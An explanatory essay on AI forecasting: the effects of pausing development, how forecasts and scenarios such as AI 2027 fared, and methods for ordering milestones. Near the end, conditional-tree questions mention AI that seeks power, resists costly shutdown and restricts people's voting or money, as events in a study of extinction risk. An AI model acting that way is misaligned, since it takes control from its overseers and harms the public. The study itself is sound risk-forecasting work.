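The forecast still depends on one kind of choice, how much to spend on AI. Its model uses an estimate of future spending, and Halstead says he now expects spending to be higher than that. Investors could therefore still make the forecast self-fulfilling.

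The group has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which countries agree to slow AI development. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described it as a proposal rather than a prediction. In the scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. A month later, the group suggested it might be better to start with domestic regulation.

### Would competition have produced the same result?

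A single decision may matter little if several companies are close to the same milestone. If three companies each have an average wait of three years, and the waits are exponential and independent, the first company reaches the milestone after one year on average. The table shows how much various pauses would delay that first arrival, both in this race and in one where the leader's average wait is 15 months and each of the other two companies has an average wait of ten years.

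| Pause | Delay with three equal companies | Delay with one company far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One company (the leader, if there is one) stops for six months | 1.7 months | 4.6 months |
| The same company stops for good | 6 months | 4 years |
| All three stop for six months | 6 months | 6 months |

The case for robustness is therefore strong when rivals are close together, but it becomes weak if one company is far ahead. It doesn't apply when a rule or a chip shortage stops them all.

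The results from autumn 2026 look more like a close race. Before OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) lists that index's scores as 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Carbon. Fable 5.2 also set the record on Epoch's index that month, above the earlier trend. The best available models kept improving despite OpenAI's pauses, though the scores can't measure how good those models would have been without the pauses.

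Rivals may also depend on the company that pauses, which the table does not account for. The AI Futures Project argues that a US slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they train their models on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods.

A better test is how soon rivals match an ability that a company has withheld. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that Anthropic cancelled the release of its Mythos model in April because the model was so good at finding software flaws, and released a more restricted version in June. On 7 August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking ability. The companies used different tests, so this is only a rough sign of when a US rival caught up, and one may have caught up earlier.

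Chinese companies seem to have taken longer to match Mythos Preview. They were about four months behind on Epoch's index, which implied a match by August. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead thought they did not have one by then. Withholding Mythos may have slowed them, since they couldn't train on the outputs of a model they couldn't use. But the index may instead understate how far behind they were, as the three forecasters also suggest.

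The most useful evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra would be its scores on long tasks done without human help, where Gangwar reports that people expected a particularly large improvement. Independent testers could give the same tasks to each rival's new models and record when one reached those scores. If rivals took no longer than they usually need to match a released model, holding GPT-6.1 Astra back made little difference to when the ability became available.

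## How recent forecasts about AI have fared

Since 2021, forecasters have published many numerical predictions about AI, and enough of the target dates have passed to compare predictions with results. The predictions cover test scores, company revenue and public opinion, mostly one to four years ahead. Some come from surveys and tournaments, and others from two detailed scenarios that contain dozens of checkable claims.

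### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2025

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI systems' scores on two benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% of the MATH problems by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best system by that date solved about half of the problems.

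Steinhardt ran a second contest for 2023 and made his own forecasts. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score no higher than that. The best score on the other benchmark, MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Both results were close to the middle of his range.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Steinhardt and the Metaculus community were the best calibrated in these contests. Superforecasters from Hypermind, a forecasting company, underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

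The Metaculus community was well calibrated about benchmarks, but its estimated date for the first truly general AI system moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Forecasters who already use all the evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so two large moves in the same direction suggest the community had been reacting too slowly. But a benchmark contest tests predictions about a score that is already rising, while a date for general AI also depends on abilities no one has yet measured.

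The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters with specialists. From June to October 2022, 169 people answered questions about AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

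The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI progress. On average, they gave the outcomes that occurred a probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. These figures depend on how finely each question divided the possible outcomes, so a low average doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. The comparison between the groups is more informative because both answered the same questions.

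The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The eighth wave, published as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked about METR's time horizon and the arrival of AGI. It was the first to repeat a question from the original wave in summer 2025. Repeating a question shows how opinions have changed, but nobody can yet score the predicted dates for AGI.

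### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, asking them to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the survey mainly tests people who already expected fast progress.

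Respondents could also give an 80% range, which should contain the outcome four times in five. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges contained it.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
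| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and may have used that figure to check the ranges.)

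The median benchmark forecasts were fairly close, except for Cybench. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10 points above it. These errors offset each other, so combining the two groups produced a better forecast than either group's own. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that o3 had beaten the earlier median before 2025 began.

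Moderate errors in the forecast scores were enough to put the benchmarks in the wrong order. The median respondent expected SWE-Bench Verified to finish 26 points ahead of Cybench, but it finished about one point behind. The gap was smaller than one Cybench task, so the final order could easily have been different. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny, and others had expected the tasks to be hard.

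In the AI Digest survey, forecasters' ranges were well calibrated for benchmarks, containing the outcome about 81% of the time on average, but were too narrow for revenue. However, only a little over a third of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and everyone was predicting the same outcomes. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini reports that people who made AI forecasts on his website were generally overconfident. The survey results support this for revenue but not for benchmarks.

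Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the corrected figure, so the starting figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually 4.8-fold.

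The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI stopped rating the fourth area, persuasion, so that question had no result.

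Those three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. But OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest said at the time that it wouldn't be able to settle the weapons question. Leaving that question out improves the score to 0.14. With so few questions, one disputed ruling can change whether the forecasts look useful.

Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on one-year benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence of which group is right about the longer term.

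### Cotra's own errors

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, for which she had made her forecast about a week before the o3 announcement. She also slightly overestimated public attention to AI.

Her worst error was on revenue. She predicted about $17 billion, and the outcome was about $30.5 billion. She had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which did come close to $17 billion. But she doesn't think the misreading caused her error, because she had probably multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected. With the corrected starting figure, her prediction would have been only somewhat too low.

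In January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours. She started from the trend since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up.

The forecast looked too low within weeks, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her guess for the end-of-year time horizon to more than 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. She found it more persuasive that Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours.

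Her original error came largely from her choice of years. If she had used METR's doubling time since 2024, she would have forecast that the five-hour record would grow to a little over 100 hours by the end of 2026. She probably expected too little from AI on METR's measure for 2026, after expecting too much on most benchmarks for 2025.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected the 50% time horizon on large software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now seems to be about 20 times as long. A forecaster could therefore be right about METR's trend and still predict that AI would become able to build large, easily checked programs much later than it did.

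### How AI 2027 compared with events

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and its authors have since compared its quantitative predictions with events. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate that AI moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace during 2025. The components differed widely:

| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
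| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of AI research, end of 2025 | Well above the early-2025 estimate | About equal to the early-2025 estimate |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Growth in computing power | | Mostly as predicted, but very uncertain for the largest training runs |

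The SWE-Bench score started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a system succeeds four times in five, is harder to grade because the forecast's published graph contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model meant to produce it.

The overall figure also depends on how one combines the predictions. It is an average across categories, a method chosen because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, with a median of 84%, so someone who chose that method could report noticeably better results from the same evidence.

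The group converts a pace into a date by dividing the predicted wait by the pace. In the scenario, AI goes during 2027 from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every mental task. That period begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 32. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 21/0.65 = 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 32/0.65 = 49 months, in mid-2029. The group also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

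Dividing every wait by 0.65 leaves the order of events unchanged, but the components moved at different speeds. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026, and AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year. If both milestones were due 20 months after publication, but revenue grew at 1.1 times the predicted pace and the research speed-up at half of it, the first would arrive after 18 months and the second after 40, almost two years apart.

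The research speed-up matters most to the scenario because it drives the feedback loop, but it is also the least certain component. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it made the estimate before METR's trial with programmers appeared. AI's help with research did grow during 2025, but from a lower starting point than the scenario assumes. The group therefore thinks the grade is arguably too harsh.

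Faster progress in early 2026 brought the scenario's dates closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. But the group had removed some predictions whose dates had passed, including the one for SWE-Bench, so some of the improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions.

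The largest forecasting error found in the August grading concerned public attention, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen. The group thinks AI had become much more prominent anyway and that they may have chosen a poor measure. A reader objected that their impression comes from the kind of people they meet. This is a good objection, since a measure chosen in advance is harder than an impression to adjust to fit one's expectations.

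*AI 2027* also has China bring its AI projects together in mid-2026 and make a major effort to obtain computing power. The authors think this had not happened by August. But the scenario was roughly right about the technical gap. It puts Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and Epoch's index suggested four months.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, covers a longer period. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and it describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, followed by systems in which several AI agents check one another's work. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had worked out the obvious next uses of the technology and been lucky with the exact years.

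Several events came at different times from those in the essay, according to Collier and Astral Codex Ten:

| Event | In the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue covers training costs within about a year | 2023 | 2023 |
| The US restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage grew worse |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022 |
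| AI propaganda spreads widely and helps to split the internet | 2024 to 2026 | Much less than predicted |

In the essay, AI companies begin to recover their training costs before the export restrictions take effect and before AI succeeds at Diplomacy. The restrictions and the Diplomacy result actually came first, because each happened more than a year earlier than he predicted, while companies began to recover their costs when he predicted.

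Kokotajlo was right that AI agents would arrive by 2025 but wrong about how developers would create them. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. They instead used mathematics, coding and web-research problems. He also points out that Cicero, the AI system that succeeded at Diplomacy, played as well as people only while its opponents didn't know they were facing a machine. By a stricter definition, its early success would count only in part.

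Collier pressed Kokotajlo on whether people who expect fast AI progress underestimate delays in the physical world. Kokotajlo conceded that he had been too optimistic about chip factories but rejected the general criticism. He had predicted that AI would have no effect on economic growth by 2026, and he had expected hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots, fewer than actually did. These examples show that he did not exaggerate AI's spread, but they don't address Collier's point about how long it takes to build things.

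*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly results give 19 correct, nine partly correct and seven wrong:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

The grader thought that claims about technology were generally more accurate than those about society. Predictions further into the future were also less accurate, although they may have been harder for other reasons. The grading is rough because it took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some scores changed after comments from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

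### The dispute over detailed scenarios

Lifland defends this way of forecasting in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Filan. He accepts that most individual details are unlikely. For example, *AI 2027* gives its AI systems a particular set of goals, which he recalled the authors considering perhaps 10% or 20% likely. They chose one set anyway to work out in detail how events could unfold and to give other people something specific to dispute.

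He also argues that a story made only of likely events would be unrealistic. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. A writer who chooses the most likely outcome every month would describe two uneventful years, but the chance of at least one extraordinary event in that time is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events.

Kokotajlo told Collier that scenarios should be used alongside ordinary probability forecasts. Writing out each step can show that an outcome is more plausible than it seemed, or that the scenario is incoherent, but it doesn't catch every mistake. Kokotajlo had expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, without working out how expensive it would be for a model to process the images or how little extra revenue the feature would bring.

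The most serious criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its dates. The blogger titotal published a long critique of the model behind them, and Lifland told Filan that he had accepted some of the technical points and changed the model. He rejected titotal's arguments that this kind of work has little value.

One weakness is the model's treatment of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, all future doublings together take 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months, so the modelled time horizon becomes infinite in just over four years. Small differences in the assumed rate of acceleration can therefore change the forecast date considerably. The AI Futures Project now acknowledges in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about the acceleration and that nobody knows what time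 horizon would amount to fully automated coding. It has added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

The dates in the *AI 2027* story also did not follow from its model. Lifland told Filan that moving the main events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the forecasts published with the story mostly explained the authors' reasoning. The story has superhuman coding AI in March 2027, but the model's median was December 2028 and Lifland's own was 2030. Readers could easily have assumed that the detailed calculations supported the story's date.

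This criticism rules out treating *AI 2027* as a calculated timetable. It does less to weaken the case for writing scenarios, because the specific claims allowed outsiders to find the errors. Lifland was disappointed that few people responded with good scenarios of their own. Without several scenarios to compare, readers can't tell which parts of the predicted order of events depend on one group's assumptions.

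### Forecasts over longer periods

The best evidence on long-range expert forecasts comes from world politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Both kinds of event are rare.

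Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short term. Long-range forecasting is therefore more promising on some topics than others, and short-term results give some guide to where it might work. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, so their results are hard to apply to AI.

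Cotra's 2020 model shows how one input can spoil a long-range AI forecast. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, which found that the model was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become. But the model assumed that algorithmic progress, the improvement in how efficiently AI systems use computing power, would be about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second, a 65-fold difference.

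Cotra had based her estimate mainly on an image-recognition task that was already easy for AI, where developers had made the simplest improvements. She had said this was the input she was least sure of. Several smaller errors pushed the result in the same direction.

### Which errors recur

Errors about benchmarks have had no consistent direction:

| Record | AI's abilities | Revenue or use | Public reaction |
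|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's first contest | Too low | | |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | About right | Too low | Too high |
| Cotra's forecasts for 2025 | Slightly too high | Too low | Slightly too high |
| *AI 2027*, graded for 2025 | Mostly too high | Slightly too low | |
| *AI 2027*, graded in August 2026 | Too high overall | | Too high |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Somewhat too low | Chatbot use too low | Propaganda too high |

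The errors about revenue and public reaction recur more consistently, and together they can reverse the predicted order of events. The median AI Digest respondent expected revenue to reach $16 billion at about the same time as the share of Americans naming technology as the main national problem reached 2%. Revenue passed $16 billion during 2025, but that share was still well below 2% at the end of the year.

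The evidence for this pattern is much weaker than the number of records suggests. The AI Digest survey, Cotra's answers and the first grading of *AI 2027* all cover the same year, so an unusual rise in OpenAI's or Anthropic's sales would affect all three. Some of the forecasts also come from the same people. Cotra answered the survey, and Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay and was the lead author of *AI 2027*. Many of the forecasters read the same work and expect rapid progress. People with different expectations might have made smaller errors about public reaction and larger ones about revenue.

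## How calibrated forecasters handle unknown order

Forecasters who don't know the order of events can still assign probabilities to the possible orders and score them later. They mostly use ordinary forecasting methods, but take extra care to identify the uncertainties that the events share.

Suppose the principal of a technical college has to decide how many programmers and plumbers to train. She asks a forecaster whether an AI system will run a large software project alone (milestone A) before a robot can do ordinary household plumbing (milestone B). As in the earlier calculation, the expected wait at today's pace is eight years for A and ten for B.

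### Splitting the question and finding base rates

The forecaster considers separately the overall pace of AI progress, the delays that could affect only one of the two milestones, and the effects on jobs once machines can do the work. Benchmark trends are evidence about pace, but they are little help in predicting the cost of a waterproof robot hand and no help in predicting whether people will allow a robot into their homes.

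In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Gopal Sarma and three colleagues at the research organisation RAND similarly separate capability, deployment and social change. They think much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from people forecasting different stages. But some of it is real, because people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

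The forecaster then looks for base rates, or how often something happened in comparable past cases. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of someone thinking of starting a company. She could look up the success rate of startups, of all new businesses or of companies her friends have founded, and then adjust it for her own plan.

People can often disagree about which cases are comparable. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe an old dispute over whether a unique event can have a probability. One reply is that every event is unique in some way, so the probability depends on which group of events one compares it with.

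Researchers in the 2016 survey predicted dates for AI milestones that put about 65% of pairs in the right order, which a forecaster can use as a rough base rate. If she calculates a 92% probability that one milestone will come before another, she should ask what she knows that the researchers didn't, or which delays she has left out.

### Drawing the dates together

To turn her beliefs about pace and delays into a probability, the forecaster runs a joint simulation of the kind described earlier, in which both milestones share one pace in each round but have separate delays. She again considers today's pace, twice that and four times that equally likely, and gives each delay a standard deviation of one year. Four rounds might look like this, with all times in years:

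| Pace | A's delay | B's delay | A arrives after | B arrives after | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | +0.6 | −0.4 | 8.6 | 9.6 | A |
| Four times as fast | +0.7 | −0.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | B |
| Twice as fast | −0.9 | +0.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 | A |
| Twice as fast | +1.1 | −0.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | B |

Over many rounds, A comes first 77% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. If the forecaster had drawn a separate pace for each milestone, A would come first only 61% of the time, because in some rounds robotics would speed up while software stayed at today's pace.

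Separate paces are plausible, since the errors in the 2016 survey clustered by field. If the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the two fields share a pace, she should average the results for shared and separate paces and forecast 69%. She can't learn from a simulation how much the fields share, but to run one she has to choose a figure that others can dispute.

Forecasters can also use the same rounds to estimate conditional probabilities. B arrives within four years in 36% of all rounds, but in 81% of the rounds where A arrives within three years, because an early A usually means that progress is fast.

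### The case for broad timelines

Each round gives a date for each milestone, and the rounds together give a distribution of dates. People with "broad timelines" spread their probability over many years instead of arguing for an early or late date.

The main argument for broad timelines is that well-informed people still disagree. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that most of the experts whose estimates fall outside it are wrong, even though those experts have seen much the same evidence. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2032 and another gives it 10%. A reader who trusts them equally can average the probabilities to get 50%. Averaging their median dates instead may give a year that both consider unlikely.

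Individual experts are often less certain than their reputations suggest. Even Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast for when AI would at least match the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks had an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. He considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then.

A minister whose forecast spans a broad range of dates can't plan around whichever plausible date is most convenient. Nor can the minister wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it may last until the event itself. Slow projects are still worthwhile. If a book on AI policy needs five years to have an effect, and there is a one in five chance that AI transforms the world before then, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

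Some people accept the broad distribution but would still devote most of their effort to preparing for early arrival. They argue that the world is least prepared for it, that it's easier to plan for a world like today's, and that the work would still be useful if AI came later. These are good reasons to give early dates extra weight in a plan, but they don't make those dates more likely.

A more serious problem for forecasts of order is that one broad distribution often covers several milestones. "Transformative AI" can mean AI that could take power from humanity, AI that leaves half of all people unable to find work, or AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. These could arrive years apart and in any order, so each needs its own dates in the simulation.

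### Resolution rules and honest probabilities

The forecaster and the principal should agree in advance how to decide which milestone came first. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and that when forecasters are wrong, they often claim the event almost happened or will happen eventually. For the college, the rules have to specify the size of the software project, the plumbing jobs, who judges the results, and what happens if neither milestone arrives by the deadline.

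Even terms that seem clear need explicit definitions. Sempere's group defined a "leading lab" as one that, within the last two years, had trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run at the time. A list of today's leading companies would miss a newcomer. For vaguer ideas, Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index, though this takes more work and can be dull for forecasters.

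Once the rules are fixed, a forecaster can expect the best Brier score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability she believes. If A comes first with probability *p* and she states *q*, her expected score is (*q* − *p*)² higher than if she had stated *p*. If A comes first 76% of the time, her expected score is 0.182 if she says 76%, 0.219 if she says 95%, and 0.25 if she says 50% to be safe.

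Honest forecasts score better only on average. On a single question, a forecaster who says 95% outscores one who says 76% whenever A comes first, which happens 76% of the time. Over 20 independent questions of this kind, the chance that the forecaster who says 95% finishes ahead falls to about 11%.

### Updating

When new evidence arrives, the forecaster should adjust her probability according to how much more likely that evidence was under one sequence of events than under the other. Suppose she considers two sequences equally likely. In one, companies automate AI research before most office work, as in *AI 2027*, and in the other they automate office work first, as Erdil and Barnett expect. She thinks the chance that AI agents will regularly finish month-long research projects without help by the end of next year is 0.6 under the first sequence and 0.3 under the second.

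If they do, the probability of the first sequence becomes:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 67%

If the agents don't succeed, the forecaster's probability falls to 0.20/0.55, or 36%. She can check these figures by taking their weighted average. The agents have a 45% chance of succeeding, and 45% of 67% plus 55% of 36% is 50%, which is where she started. If she expects her probability to be higher next year whatever happens, she should raise it now.

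Prediction markets, where people bet on events, seem to pass this test. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compared Polymarket prices before and after 2,088 pieces of news. Whatever the starting price, the average price afterwards was within one percentage point of it.

The best evidence on how people should update their forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of the project's forecasters on 481 questions. The most accurate ones changed their forecasts often and by small amounts. A typical forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed them by 11.

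Making small changes would not necessarily make someone accurate. People who made small changes had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with changes 20% to 30% larger, accuracy improved by about 0.3%. There is stronger evidence that frequent updating itself helps, because people who updated often started no better than others but had the most accurate final forecasts.

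The project also trained a randomly chosen half of its forecasters for about an hour on base rates, conflicting sources and updating. Their accuracy improved by 8% to 10%. Scientific American reports that they also began to update more often and in smaller steps. The training wasn't designed to produce that pattern, which suggests that frequent, small updates follow from weighing evidence well. Strong evidence still warrants a large change, such as the one from 50% to 67%.

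More research can also raise confidence faster than accuracy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks two AI forecasters as they look for information. On one set of 229 questions, the first forecaster's average Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160, with little gain in the last quarter of its research. The second became more confident on all three question sets, but the paper reports better forecasts on only two.

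### Conditional questions and trees

In a conditional question, forecasters give one forecast if an event happens and another if it doesn't. This shows the principal what would change the forecast, which a single probability doesn't. *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions* describes a version for dates, in which forecasters can enter one distribution for when people will reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit and another if it doesn't.

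*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, if AI systems beat human researchers on month-long projects. Reaching that milestone would bring the superforecasters close to the experts' current view. A forecaster who holds both the 8% and 18% estimates can't consistently give the milestone more than a 44% chance, because a higher chance would push the overall forecast above 8%.

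Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts to be conditional on decisions, since a government can't learn much from a 20% chance of some event about whether a policy would change it. But conditional forecasts don't always measure cause and effect. For example, programmers' jobs may be more likely to disappear if colleges train fewer programmers, even if the training cuts don't cause the losses, because colleges cut places when hiring falls.

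People can also use conditional questions to compare their reasoning. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. Two forecasters who disagree about AI can then see whether they disagree about how likely a particular event is or about what would follow from it.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find the most useful forecasting questions. A conditional tree starts with an ultimate question and branches at earlier events that would change the answer. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts and three superforecasters named events that would change their minds, each with at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers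 turned these into 75 questions with precise rules.

They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer to a question would reduce uncertainty on average. Let *p* be the current probability of the ultimate outcome and *c* the probability that the earlier event happens. If it happens, *p* becomes p₁, and if it doesn't, *p* becomes p₀. Then:

value of information = H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀)

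Here H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). It measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 at even odds.

In the example of the rival sequences, the question about month-long research projects has a value of 0.067 bits, so its answer would remove 6.7% of the uncertainty on average. A different event might prove the first sequence right but have only a 2% chance of happening even if that sequence is true. A question about that event would have a value of about 0.010 bits, because the event probably won't happen. A forecaster who looks only for decisive evidence may therefore learn very little from the questions she chooses.

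Eight superforecasters made quick estimates for all 75 questions. The researchers then chose a shorter list for closer study by the superforecasters and 11 experts. The table shows how much of their uncertainty about extinction each group expected four of the answers to remove:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
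| By 2050, developers have to spend over $5 million to shut down an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AGI passes tests of whether it is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2040, AI reaches "human-machine intelligence parity" on Metaculus | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the parity question as a poor guide to AI's impact. The superforecasters in effect agreed, but the experts found it fairly informative. The groups also began with very different average estimates of the probability of extinction, 0.25% for the superforecasters and 16.8% for the experts, so which question is most useful depends partly on what a person already believes.

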